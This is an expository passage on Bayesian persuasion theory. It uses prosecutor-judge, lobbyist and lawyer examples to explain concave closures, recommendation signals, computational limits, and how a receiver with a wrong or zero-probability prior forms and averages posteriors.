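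This can happen even when the receiver has only two actions. Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know how sure the judge has to be before she convicts, and he thinks every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. At belief μ, she convicts with probability μ, so v̂(μ) = μ. The forensic test now produces 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.125 = 0.3 convictions per defendant. Every other investigation, including none, produces the same number because the average posterior equals the prior. That equality no longer holds in general when the receiver's prior is wrong.

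Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example contains all three shapes. A politician sets a policy equal to her expectation of ω, the socially best policy, which lies between 0 and 1. A lobbyist can commission a study of ω. His own ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme position above 1 and α measures how much he cares about the facts. Both lose the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal. If m is the politician's expectation of ω, the lobbyist's value function is

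v̂(μ) = (2α − 1)m² + terms that are linear in μ.

The linear terms have the same average under every study, so the lobbyist's choice depends only on the sign of 2α − 1. He commissions a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if α is below 1/2. If α is exactly 1/2, he is indifferent among all studies, even though he still prefers some posteriors to others. The extreme position ω* makes him worse off but does not affect his choice.

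The lobbyist never wants a slanted study in this model. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that industry-funded studies, by contrast, often favour the industry. They suggest that where slanted studies do benefit the lobbyist, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be able to distort the results afterwards, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### Why recommending an action is enough

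The sender needs only messages that recommend an action. Suppose an investigation has three results that lead the judge to convict, at beliefs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. If the prosecutor replaces all three with the single message "convict", the judge's belief after seeing it is a weighted average of the three, which is still above 0.5, so she convicts the same defendants as before. The argument works for any receiver because her expected payoff from each action is linear in her belief, so an action that is best at several beliefs is also best at their average.

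This turns the sender's problem into a linear programme, meaning the maximisation of a linear expression under linear constraints. Let x be the probability of recommending conviction for a guilty defendant and y the probability for an innocent one. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y. The judge must be willing to follow each recommendation:

- "Convict": 0.3x ≥ 0.7y
- "Acquit": 0.7(1 − y) ≥ 0.3(1 − x)

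Raising x increases convictions and relaxes both constraints, so x = 1. The first constraint then allows y up to 3/7, which gives the same solution as the graph. The general programme has one variable for each combination of state and action, and one constraint for each ordered pair of actions. Each constraint ensures that the receiver, when recommended the first action in the pair, does not prefer the second.

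Dughmi gives an example with too many states to graph but recommendations that are easy to describe. An adviser has several students, and a company will hire one of them. Each student is equally likely to be weak, a short-term achiever or a long-term achiever, and these are worth 0, slightly more than 1, and 2 to the company. The adviser wants the company to hire a short-term achiever. He recommends one whenever he has one, and otherwise recommends a student at random. The company follows his advice because a student he passes over is on average worth no more than the one he recommends. With ten students, the company hires a short-term achiever about 98 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the adviser said nothing and under 2 percent if he disclosed everything.

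### How many messages the sender needs

Since recommendations are enough, the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. He also never needs more messages than there are states, as Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in their web appendix. On the graph, all the posteriors of an optimal signal lie where v̂ touches one straight line or, with more than two states, one flat surface. The sender can therefore drop some of them and reweight the rest without changing his payoff, as long as the beliefs still average to the prior. Beliefs about n states have n − 1 free dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem he can always do this with at most n of the original posteriors.

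The sender needs no more messages than the number of states or the number of actions open to the receiver, whichever is smaller. A prosecutor facing a judge who can choose among ten sentences needs only two messages if the defendant is either guilty or innocent. A seller whose product could suit a buyer in a thousand different ways also needs only two if the buyer's only choice is whether to buy.

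A sender with fewer messages than this can lose a lot. In an example from Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, a politician shows online advertisements to voters who are opposed to him, weakly aligned or strongly aligned, with probabilities 0.65, 0.1 and 0.25. A voter clicks if she is at least 2/3 sure that she is weakly aligned, and donates if she is at least 2/3 sure that she is strongly aligned. The politician values the two responses equally. His best signal uses three messages:

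| Belief (opposed, weak, strong) | How often | Voter's response |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 47.5% | hides the advertisement |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 15% | clicks |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 37.5% | donates |

He gets a click or a donation 52.5 percent of the time. With only two messages, he does best by giving up the clicks and keeping the donations, which he gets 37.5 percent of the time. The ordinary concave closure overstates what he can achieve with two messages because it allows averages of three points. Aybas and Turkel replace it with a "k-concavification", which averages at most k points when the sender has k messages.

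### Ties, restricted signals and efficiency

The closure relies on the receiver breaking ties in the sender's favour. This matters little for the prosecutor. If he doubts that the judge will convict at a belief of exactly 0.5, he can aim for a belief of 0.51 and still get convictions in 0.3/0.51, or about 59 percent, of cases.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, change the example so that it does matter. The prior is 0.25, and the judge can convict with either a life sentence or the death penalty, which she considers equally just. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and a death sentence at −1. The closure gives him 0.5. But if the judge always chooses death when she convicts, the same signal gives him −0.5, so he does better by revealing nothing. Stronger evidence doesn't help, because the judge is indifferent between the two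 sentences at every belief. Lipnowski and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions, the closure gives the only equilibrium payoff if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the unique best action at some belief. This condition fails only when payoffs coincide exactly, as they do for this judge.

The method also assumes that the signal can depend on the whole state. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a sender whose sources each see only one part of the state. Suppose a product has two independent components, each equally likely to add 1 or −2 to its value, and a buyer adopts it if she expects the total to be at least 0. An inspector who sees both components can give the same favourable report unless both add −2. The expected total after that report is 0, so the buyer adopts 75 percent of the time. If each supplier can test only its own component,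 the buyer adopts at most 60 percent of the time, because neither supplier can make its report depend on what the other found.

The closure maximises the sender's payoff without regard to the receiver's welfare, so the outcome may be inefficient, meaning that another way of matching actions to states would make one of them better off and neither worse off. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, credit Ichihashi with showing that this is impossible when the receiver has two actions, and find that it is often possible when she has more. Except with coincidental payoffs, an outcome can be efficient only if the number of actions used in each state, added up over states, is less than the number of players plus the number of states. The prosecutor's solution meets this condition, since it uses one action for the guilty and two for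 the innocent, and the total of three is less than four. When the receiver chooses between a safe action and several risky ones that the sender prefers, the sender's best signal often fails this condition.

### Computing the closure with many states

A graph can solve the problem only when there are two or three states. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's expectation of ω, one can draw a simpler graph with that expectation on the horizontal axis. The closure of this graph shows whether persuasion helps, but it can exaggerate by how much. Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which ω is −1, 0 or 1, the receiver's action equals her expectation, and the sender's payoff is the square of the action. The closure on the simpler graph is 1 everywhere. But if the three states are equally likely, the best signal is full disclosure, which yields only 2/3. The sender cannot get 1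 because the receiver would always have to be certain that ω is −1 or certain that it is 1, and ω is 0 a third of the time.

The linear programme works whenever the states can be listed, but there can be too many to list. If an employer is choosing among 30 candidates, each of whom could be one of three types, there are about 206 trillion states. Dughmi surveys algorithms for such cases. When the candidates' qualities are independent and follow the same distribution, there is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of candidates and types. When they are independent but follow different distributions, even computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Limiting the number of messages makes the problem harder. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note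 in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* that it is then NP-hard in general to guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best payoff.

Approximate solutions are easier to find if the receiver tolerates small errors. Dughmi and Xu's method draws a random sample of states, adds the actual one, and solves the linear programme as if these were the only states, with slightly relaxed constraints. The sender's payoff is close to the best possible, but the method assumes that the receiver follows the recommendation even when another action would be slightly better for her. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers a receiver who may take any action that is nearly optimal for her. Recommending a single action is then not always enough, though an efficient algorithm still exists when the number of states is small.

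Another approach, which Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024) trace through several recent papers, uses duality. A proposed signal is optimal if there is a linear function of beliefs that lies on or above v̂ everywhere and whose value at the prior equals the signal's payoff. Finding such a function avoids constructing the whole closure. In the prosecutor example, the line 2μ is such a function.

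## Testing a distribution of posteriors when the receiver's prior is wrong

Suppose the prosecutor runs the investigation that gets 60 percent of defendants convicted when the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, but only 20 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge still believes that 30 percent are. She knows that the investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones, so her belief that a defendant is guilty still ends up at either 0.5 or 0.

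How often she reaches each belief does change. Of 350 defendants, 70 are guilty and 280 are innocent, and the investigation reports "guilty" for all 70 and for 120 of the 280. The judge therefore holds the belief 0.5 in 190 of the 350 cases, or 54.3 percent. Her average posterior is 0.271, which equals neither her prior nor the true one, although she has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

Alonso and Câmara work out which distributions of posteriors are possible when the receiver's prior is wrong. They suggest that this can happen because there is too little evidence or too few records for people to agree on a prior, or because the receiver doesn't realise that the sender already had private information when he chose the experiment. Both parties still understand the signal correctly (a wrong signal model needs a different test), and until the end of this section the receiver's prior gives every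 state positive probability.

### Converting the receiver's posterior into the correct one

After message s, the judge's posterior is μ(ω) = π(s|ω) q(ω) / Q(s), where Q(s) is the total probability she gave to that message. Let r(ω) = p(ω)/q(ω) be the prior ratio, which says how much more likely a state is than she thinks. Here r is 2/3 for guilt and 8/7 for innocence. Multiplying her posterior by r replaces her prior with the true one in the numerator:

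r(ω) μ(ω) = π(s|ω) p(ω) / Q(s).

Summing both sides over states gives Σ r(ω′) μ(ω′) = P(s)/Q(s), where P(s) is the true probability of the message. Dividing the previous line by this sum cancels Q(s) and leaves π(s|ω) p(ω) / P(s), which is the correct posterior. So

ν(ω) = r(ω) μ(ω) / Σ r(ω′) μ(ω′).

The formula does not contain the signal, so anyone who knows the two priors can convert the judge's belief into the correct one without knowing which investigation she saw. When she believes guilt has probability 0.5, the correct probability is (2/3 × 0.5) / (2/3 × 0.5 + 8/7 × 0.5) = 7/19, or 0.368. This matches the count, since 70 of the 190 defendants the investigation reports as guilty are in fact guilty.

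The denominator, R(μ), equals P(s)/Q(s), the ratio of how often a message occurs to how often the receiver expects it. The judge expects "guilty" reports 60 percent of the time and gets them 54.3 percent of the time, so R is 0.905. For "innocent" reports, R is 1.143. Alonso and Câmara show that messages that surprise the receiver tend to come from states she underrates. Here, the judge underrates innocence and sees more "innocent" reports than she expects.

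With two states, the conversion is simpler in odds. The correct odds of guilt are the judge's odds multiplied by a constant, the ratio of the true prior odds to hers:

k = (0.2/0.8) / (0.3/0.7) = 7/12.

The same constant applies after every message. A belief of 0.5 should be 0.368, a belief of 0.9 should be 0.84, and a belief of 0.99 should be 0.983. Strong evidence shrinks the error in the probability, but the odds stay wrong by the same factor until the judge is certain.

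### The condition that replaces Bayes plausibility

Imagine an observer who has the true prior and sees the same messages as the judge. His posteriors are the correct ones, so the ordinary test applies to them, and they must average to p. Writing each correct posterior as r(ω) μ(ω)/R(μ) and dividing by r(ω) turns this into a condition on the judge's own beliefs:

Σ τ(μ) μ(ω) / R(μ) = q(ω) for every state ω,

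where the sum runs over her posteriors and τ(μ) is the true frequency of each. Some signal produces τ if and only if this condition holds.

The receiver expects to hold the belief μ with frequency τ(μ)/R(μ). Her posteriors must average to her prior when weighted by these expected frequencies rather than the true ones. If her prior is correct, the expected and true frequencies are the same, and the condition reduces to Bayes plausibility.

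The prosecutor's investigation passes:

| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" | Average at true frequencies | Average at expected frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.543 | 0.457 | | |
| Frequency the judge expects | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.271 | 0.3 |
| Correct belief in guilt | 0.368 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.221 |

It is enough to check either the average that should equal the judge's prior, 0.3, or the one that should equal the true prior, 0.2. Each posterior must be converted before averaging because the conversion is not linear. Converting the judge's average posterior of 0.271 directly would give 0.179 instead of 0.2, and an observer would wrongly reject the distribution.

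To build the signal, apply the formula for a correct prior to the correct posteriors:

π(s|ω) = τ(s) ν_s(ω) / p(ω) = τ(s) μ_s(ω) / (q(ω) R(μ_s)).

The new condition makes these probabilities sum to one over messages in each state. The receiver reaches the intended posterior because, after message s, the factor τ(s)/R(μ_s) is the same in every state and cancels from Bayes' rule. For the "guilty" report, the formula gives 0.543 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.905) = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.543 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.905) = 3/7 for innocent ones, as in the original investigation.

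A wrong prior also changes the limit on how often an extreme belief can occur. A judge with a correct prior of 0.3 can hold a belief of 0.9 in at most a third of cases. If the judge's prior is 0.3 but the true probability of guilt is 0.2, we multiply that limit by R(0.9) = 0.714, which gives 23.8 percent. To reach this limit, the investigation must send the message that leads to the 0.9 belief to every guilty defendant and to about 5 percent of the innocent.

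Alonso and Câmara show that a receiver's mistaken prior does not give the sender more distributions to choose from. Each of the receiver's posteriors corresponds to exactly one correct posterior, so each distribution that is possible at a wrong prior corresponds to exactly one that is possible at the correct prior. The set of possible distributions is different, though, and may suit the sender better or worse.

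### Evidence that arrives in stages

If a Bayesian's prior is wrong, her odds are off by the same factor at every stage. If the prosecutor orders another investigation after the one above, the judge's posterior becomes her new prior, and the correct odds are still 7/12 of hers. An observer can therefore apply the test to her final beliefs without knowing how many rounds of evidence led to them.

This is not true of a receiver who departs from Bayes' rule, because she can start with the correct prior and later hold a wrong one. After a positive forensic test, for example, the underreacting judge from the first section has a belief of 0.525 when it should be 0.75. If the laboratory then runs an independent second test of the same kind, the result will be positive 55 percent of the time, but she expects this only 41.5 percent of the time.

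Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study what a sender can do with such a receiver. With one experiment, a distribution of her posteriors is possible exactly when it averages to the prior and no posterior is too far from the prior. If a judge moves her belief half as far as Bayes' rule requires, the probability she assigns to each state can't fall below half its prior value, so her belief in guilt stays between 0.15 and 0.65. With several experiments, the average no longer has to equal the prior, because the receiver and the sender disagree after the first message.

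### When the observer does not know the true prior

An observer often knows the receiver's prior but not the actual probability of each state. For example, a judge might have a prior of 0.5 and a posterior that is always 0.2 or 0.8. If her prior were correct, each posterior would occur half the time, but an observer might find her at 0.8 in 70 percent of cases.

Her prior and her two posteriors determine the signal. She must expect each posterior half the time, so the message that leads to 0.8 has probability 0.8 for guilty defendants and 0.2 for innocent ones. If the true prior is p, the message occurs with frequency 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Each frequency therefore implies one true prior:

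| How often the judge's belief is 0.8 | True prior probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 35% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 5/6 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | none (it would have to be 7/6) |

If the judge's belief is 0.8 in 70 percent of cases and 0.2 in the rest, then five in six defendants are guilty. With p = 5/6, the conversion formula turns these beliefs into correct posteriors of 0.952 and 0.556. Their average is 0.7 × 0.952 + 0.3 × 0.556 = 0.833, which matches p up to rounding.

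An error about the base rate cannot produce a frequency of 90 percent, because the message would reach only 80 percent of defendants even if all of them were guilty. A judge with this record must have misunderstood the signal or not used Bayes' rule.

When there are more than two posteriors, the observer can use a simple test based on odds. Some true prior strictly between 0 and 1 fits an informative distribution if and only if

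- the judge's posterior odds of guilt, averaged over cases, exceed her prior odds of guilt, and
- her posterior odds of innocence, averaged over cases, exceed her prior odds of innocence.

To see why, let a = μ/q and b = (1 − μ)/(1 − q) for each posterior μ, where q is her prior probability of guilt. Then R(μ) = pa + (1 − p)b. The new condition requires the average of a/R and the average of b/R, both taken at true frequencies, to equal one. The average of R/R is always one, so it is enough for the two averages to equal each other:

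Σ τ(μ) (a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b) = 0.

The left-hand side falls as p rises, so at most one p satisfies the equation. A solution between 0 and 1 exists if the left-hand side is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1. Since a/b is the posterior odds of guilt divided by the prior odds, these are the two conditions above. The solution is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of p, the true prior that makes the observed frequencies most probable.

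In the running example, the prior odds are 1. At a frequency of 90 percent, the average odds of guilt are 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 3.625, which passes. But the average odds of innocence are 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.625, which fails. At 70 percent, the averages are 2.875 and 1.375, and both pass.

### Recovering the receiver's prior

Now suppose the observer knows the true prior, perhaps from later court records, but not the judge's prior. If he also knows the probability of each message in each state, he can recover her prior from any one message that leaves her uncertain. He divides her posterior for each state by the probability of the message in that state and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, suppose the judge believes guilt and innocence equally likely after a "guilty" report, which the prosecutor's investigation produces with probability 1 if the defendant is guilty and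 3/7 if he is innocent. The division gives 0.5/1 = 0.5 for guilt and 0.5/(3/7) = 1.167 for innocence, which rescale to a prior of 0.3 and 0.7. Every other message that leaves her uncertain has to give the same prior.

If he does not know the investigation, he needs the whole distribution of her posteriors. Return to the judge whose belief is 0.8 in 90 percent of cases and 0.2 in the rest, and suppose that half of all defendants are guilty. A prior of 0.5 cannot explain this, but a different prior might. The unknown is k, the true prior odds divided by hers. Converting both beliefs and requiring the results to average to 0.5 gives

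0.9 × 0.8k/(0.8k + 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.2k/(0.2k + 0.8) = 0.5,

which simplifies to k² + 3k − 1 = 0. The only positive solution is k = 0.303. Since the true odds are 1, the judge's prior odds are 1/0.303 = 3.30, and her prior probability of guilt is about 0.77. The investigation must then send the incriminating message to 98.6 percent of guilty defendants and 81.4 percent of innocent ones. She expects to see it 94.6 percent of the time.

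When there are two states, no other prior fits, however many posteriors there are. A posterior μ converts to kμ/(kμ + 1 − μ). If every μ is strictly between 0 and 1, each converted posterior rises continuously from 0 towards 1 as k increases, and so does their average. The average therefore equals the true prior at exactly one value of k, which gives exactly one prior for the receiver.

With two states, if the receiver is never certain and her prior is unknown, every distribution of posteriors is consistent with some prior. An observer therefore needs to know her prior to run a test that can fail.

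The test regains some power when the judge is sometimes certain, because conversion leaves beliefs of 0 and 1 unchanged. Suppose she is sometimes certain of guilt, sometimes certain of innocence and sometimes unsure. Her beliefs can be explained by some prior of hers only if the true probability of guilt is greater than how often she is certain of guilt, and the true probability of innocence is greater than how often she is certain of innocence. If she is always certain, the true probability of guilt must equal how often she is certain of guilt. In that case, every prior she might have had fits equally well, because a fully revealing signal leads everyone to the same beliefs.

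#### More than two states

With more states, this is an old problem in matrix theory. The posteriors form a table with entry μ_s(ω) in row s and column ω. Multiplying each column by r(ω) and each row by τ(s)/R(μ_s) turns the entries into τ(s) ν_s(ω), the true frequency with which message s and state ω occur together. Row s of the new table must therefore sum to the observed frequency τ(s), and column ω must sum to the true prior p(ω). Recovering the receiver's prior means finding row and column multipliers that give these totals.

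*Diagonal equivalence to matrices with prescribed row and column sums. II* (Sinkhorn, 1974) proves that such multipliers exist whenever some non-negative table has the required totals and zeros in the same places as the original. If every posterior gives every state positive probability, the original has no zeros, and the table with entries τ(s) p(ω) meets this condition. *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form* (Idel, 2016) shows that the multipliers for a table with only positive entries are unique up to a constant factor. The receiver's prior is proportional to p(ω)/r(ω) and must sum to one, so the constant does not affect it. Exactly one receiver's prior therefore fits when there are finitely many states and all posteriors have full support.

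Idel also describes a simple way to compute the multipliers, which rescales each row to its required total, then does the same for each column, and repeats until both sets of totals are right. Engineers, statisticians and economists have rediscovered this procedure many times, with uses that go back at least to telephone forecasting in the 1930s. It is often used to adjust a survey to known population totals. In the running case, the implied prior is 0.740, 0.765 and 0.767 after the first three rounds, and the limit is 0.768. The first round always gives the average posterior, which would be the right answer if the receiver's prior were correct.

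If the table contains zeros, more than one receiver's prior may fit, or none may. Suppose a defendant may be innocent, guilty of manslaughter or guilty of murder. In 40 percent of cases an investigation convinces the judge that he is innocent, and in the other 60 percent it leaves her evenly split between manslaughter and murder. For any prior to fit, she must be certain of innocence exactly when the defendant is innocent, so 40 percent of defendants must be innocent. If half are innocent, no prior fits. If the true prior is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), she must have started out thinking manslaughter and murder equally likely, but her prior for innocence could have been anything strictly between 0 and 1.

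A sender usually has to choose his signal before he can learn from the receiver's reactions. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) considers a sender who knows only that the receiver's prior gives each state at least a certain probability.

### When the ordinary test misses a wrong prior

The receiver's average posterior can exactly equal her prior even when that prior is wrong, so an observer who compares the two can miss the error. Suppose there are three equally likely states, in which the message "high" arrives with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but the receiver's prior is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Her average posterior equals her prior because "high" has probability 0.5 under both her prior and the true one.

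She expects the high message with probability 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Its true probability is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, which is also 0.5. Her posteriors are:

| Message | True frequency | Receiver's posterior | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.133, 0.333, 0.533) |
| Low | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) |
| Average | | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |

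The receiver's posteriors average to her prior. She gives the middle state too much probability and the outer states too little, but these errors cancel when she forecasts how often each message occurs. In general, a distribution of posteriors passes the ordinary test against the receiver's own prior if every message occurs as often as she expects. An observer cannot tell from this data whether the true prior is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the receiver's own prior or any other mixture of the two.

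With two states, any informative signal will reveal that the receiver's prior is wrong, given enough data. For example, a judge who overestimates the probability of guilt expects the messages that are more common for guilty defendants to occur more often than they do. With three or more states, there is always an informative two-message signal whose messages occur as often as the receiver expects, so their frequencies do not reveal the error. A signal that fully reveals the state does expose the error, because the receiver sees how often each state occurs, and these frequencies differ from her prior.

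A more natural example is Senkov and Kerman's company, which wrongly treats a project's sustainability and profitability as independent. Suppose a study reveals only whether the project is sustainable. The company correctly expects a favourable result 35 percent of the time. After either result, it still puts the chance of profit at 30 percent. Its posteriors average to its prior for all four combinations of sustainability and profitability, so the distribution passes the test.

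In fact, 43 percent of sustainable projects are profitable. A study of sustainability alone or profitability alone won't reveal the company's error. But one that reports whether a project is both would, because 15 percent of projects are both and the company expects 10.5 percent.

Comparing the average posterior with the true prior is a stronger test. In the three-state example, the average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and the true prior is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the distribution fails. If all the posteriors have full support and average to the true prior, then weighting the rows of the table of posteriors by their frequencies gives the right column totals, so r(ω) = 1 in every state solves the scaling problem. This solution is unique up to a constant, so the receiver's prior must be correct. Therefore, if the receiver never rules out a state, an observer who knows the true prior and can assume that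 the receiver understands the signal and uses Bayes' rule will always detect a wrong prior with this test.

### Receivers who rule out a state that can occur

The conversion formula divides by q(ω), so it fails if the receiver gives zero probability to a state that can occur. Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, studies this case. His example is a lawyer who wants a judge to award his client the largest possible refund. The damage is 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars, with true probabilities 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge thinks it can only be 0 or 2 dollars, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Her relative odds for these two are right, but half the time the damage is an amount she considers impossible. She wants to award the exact damage and gets nothing for coming close.

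The receiver's response to evidence depends on whether she thought it could occur. Suppose her prior rules out damage of 1 or 3 dollars. If the evidence is possible when the damage is 0 or 2 dollars, she applies Bayes' rule and continues to rule out 1 and 3 dollars, so her posterior depends only on the relative probabilities of the states she allows. For example, if a report arrives almost always when the damage is 1 dollar, very rarely when it is 2 dollars and never otherwise, she becomes certain that the damage is 2 dollars, although the correct belief is that it is almost certainly 1 dollar.

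The correct posterior still determines the receiver's, but different correct posteriors can now lead to the same receiver posterior. A judge who is certain of 2 dollars may have seen evidence that proves it or evidence that almost proves 1 dollar.

When no evidence surprises the receiver, the test for a distribution of her posteriors splits the cases by whether she has ruled out the true state. The cases in which she allows the true state must satisfy the replacement condition, with the true prior rescaled to the states she allows. The remaining cases can be spread in any way over the same posteriors, because the sender can attach a state she has ruled out to any message she expects. In the example, the damage is 0 or 2 dollars in half of the cases, and the judge's belief that it is 2 dollars must average 0.3 over that half. Over the other half, this belief can average anything from 0 to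 1. Her overall average can therefore be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65, although her prior is 0.3.

#### Evidence the receiver thought impossible

Evidence that the judge considered impossible, such as proof that the damage is 3 dollars, makes Bayes' rule divide zero by zero. Galperti assumes that she then adopts a new prior that allows for the evidence and applies Bayes' rule to that. In the example, her fallback prior is the lawyer's, which is correct. The lawyer's best investigation uses both kinds of evidence:

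| When the lawyer's evidence arises | Frequency | Judge's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when damage is 0 | 20% | certain of 0 | certain of 0 |
| When damage is 0 or 2 | 30% | 0 and 2 equally likely | 0 and 2 equally likely |
| When damage is 1 and, very rarely, 2 | 30% | certain of 2 | almost certain of 1 |
| When damage is 1 or 3 | 20% | 1 and 3 equally likely | 1 and 3 equally likely |

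The average refund is about 1.8 dollars, compared with at most 1.6 if the lawyer never surprises the judge and 1.5 if he never hides a state from her. He can get as close to 1.8 as he likes but cannot reach it, because the evidence in the third row must sometimes occur when the damage is 2 dollars. If it never did, the judge would switch from being certain of 2 dollars to being certain of 1.

Galperti proves that these jumps occur in general, and that two other limits apply to any receiver of this kind. She can never give positive probability to both a state her original prior allowed and one it ruled out. The sender also cannot surprise her more often than the states she ruled out occur, which is half the time for this judge.

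The rule for choosing a new prior is an extra assumption, and it affects which posteriors are possible. The published version, *Persuasion* (Galperti, 2019), analyses when a persuader benefits from changing a listener's worldview and when from concealing evidence against it. In the online appendix, Galperti considers a receiver with a ranked list of fallback priors, who uses the highest one that the evidence does not contradict. Adding fallback priors further shrinks the set of possible posteriors, because each posterior can give positive probability only to states that one prior on the list allows and all earlier ones rule out.

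He also considers a model by Ortoleva in which the receiver picks the fallback prior that looks most likely given the evidence. Her belief can then jump from one surprising message to another. In an example with four equally likely states, when the correct probability of the fourth state rises past 1/3, the receiver changes fallback priors and her belief in the third state falls abruptly from 2/3 to 1/3.

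A zero prior behaves differently from a very small positive one. Another example in the appendix has two equally likely states, which we can call guilt and innocence. If the judge gives guilt a probability of 1 percent, a message sent for all guilty defendants and about 2 percent of innocent ones raises her belief in guilt to 1/3, and she receives it 51 percent of the time. As her prior approaches zero, a suitable signal can still bring her to 1/3 about half the time. At exactly zero, no signal can, because she is certain of innocence after any evidence that an innocent defendant could have produced and certain of guilt after any other evidence.

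## Predicting how the receiver's average belief moves

The judge in the last section started with a belief of 0.3 when only 20 percent of defendants were guilty, and her average belief after the investigation was 0.271. Someone who knew the true prior could have predicted the direction of that change before the investigation began. If her prior had been correct, he should have expected no change on average, whatever the signal. Since it was too high, he should have expected her average belief to fall by an amount that depends on how informative the signal is, but not below 0.2.

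### Two states

Let A be the judge's average belief in guilt across guilty defendants, and B her average belief in guilt across innocent ones. Both depend on her prior q and on the signal. Neither depends on the true prior p, which only determines how many defendants of each kind there are. (Here p and q are probabilities of guilt.) Her average posterior is therefore pA + (1 − p)B. If p were equal to q, the average would have to be q, so qA + (1 − q)B = q. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

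average posterior = q + (A − B)(p − q).

The receiver's average belief moves from q towards p and covers a fraction A − B of the distance. In the prosecutor's investigation, A is 0.5 and B is 3/7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.214, so the average moves 2/7 of the way from 0.3 to 0.2, to about 0.271. The forensic test from the first section has A = 0.5625 and B = 0.1875, so it would move the average 3/8 of the way, to 0.2625.

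The fraction cannot exceed 1 because A and B are both probabilities. It cannot be negative because a Bayesian's belief in the true state never falls on average, which makes A at least q and B at most q. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves this for any number of states and traces it to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who credited a stronger version to Turing. In the paper's example, someone gives a 10 percent chance to a die being loaded so that it shows five 1/5 of the time instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, a single throw has an 80 percent chance of lowering her belief that it is loaded to 0.096 and a 20 percent chance of raising it to 0.118, for an average of 0.1006. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) extends the result from averages to whole distributions. The judge's belief in guilt exceeds any given level at least as often for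 guilty defendants as she expects it to for all defendants.

The fraction also measures how informative the signal is. A message that leaves the judge at belief μ reaches guilty defendants μ/q times as often as she expects it overall, and innocent ones (1 − μ)/(1 − q) times as often. Using these ratios to compute A and B gives

A − B = Var(μ) / (q(1 − q)),

where the variance of her posteriors uses the frequencies she expects. With no information her belief never changes, so the variance is zero and the average stays at q. With full disclosure the variance is q(1 − q), the largest possible, and the average reaches p.

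Between these limits, more information always brings the average closer to p. One signal is more informative than another, in David Blackwell's sense, if randomly scrambling its messages, independently of the state, can reproduce the other signal. Scrambling replaces some posteriors with averages of them, which can only lower the variance.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version of this result. In their setup, two people have different priors, and each knows the other's. They agree on how likely each message is in each state. One of them forecasts the other's average posterior, using her own prior to work out how often each message will occur. She expects a more informative signal to move the other person's average posterior closer to her own prior. If her prior is the true one, her forecast equals the other person's actual average posterior.

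### More than two states

With more states, the theorem concerns the receiver's expectation of a numerical state, such as the damage in a lawsuit. Suppose the receiver's prior mean is too high. Then the theorem gives

true prior mean ≤ average after the more informative signal ≤ average after the less informative signal ≤ receiver's prior mean.

If her prior mean is too low, the inequalities reverse. This requires two assumptions, both of which always hold when there are only two states:

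- The prior ratio p(ω)/q(ω) never changes direction as the state rises. If the receiver's prior is too high, the ratio falls or stays level all the way up. Economists call such priors likelihood-ratio ordered.
- The messages can be ranked from low to high so that, of any two, the higher one becomes relatively more likely as the state rises. This is the monotone likelihood-ratio property.

The proof treats the more informative signal as the less informative one followed by extra evidence. After the first message, the receiver expects the extra evidence to leave her mean unchanged. An observer with a lower prior also has a lower belief after that message, so he expects lower messages from the extra evidence than she does. Lower messages reduce her mean, so he expects the extra evidence to lower it.

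Alonso and Câmara give an example that violates the second assumption. A policy's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. A politician gives these values probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and a bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so their means are 1.1 and 1.7. A pilot study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's mean falls to 1.5, and otherwise it rises to 1.83. The politician thinks the second result has probability 0.9, so she expects the bureaucrat's mean to rise to 1.8 on average, further from her own. The study's messages cannot be ranked because "not 1.5" is more likely when the benefit is 1 or 2 than when it is 1.5.

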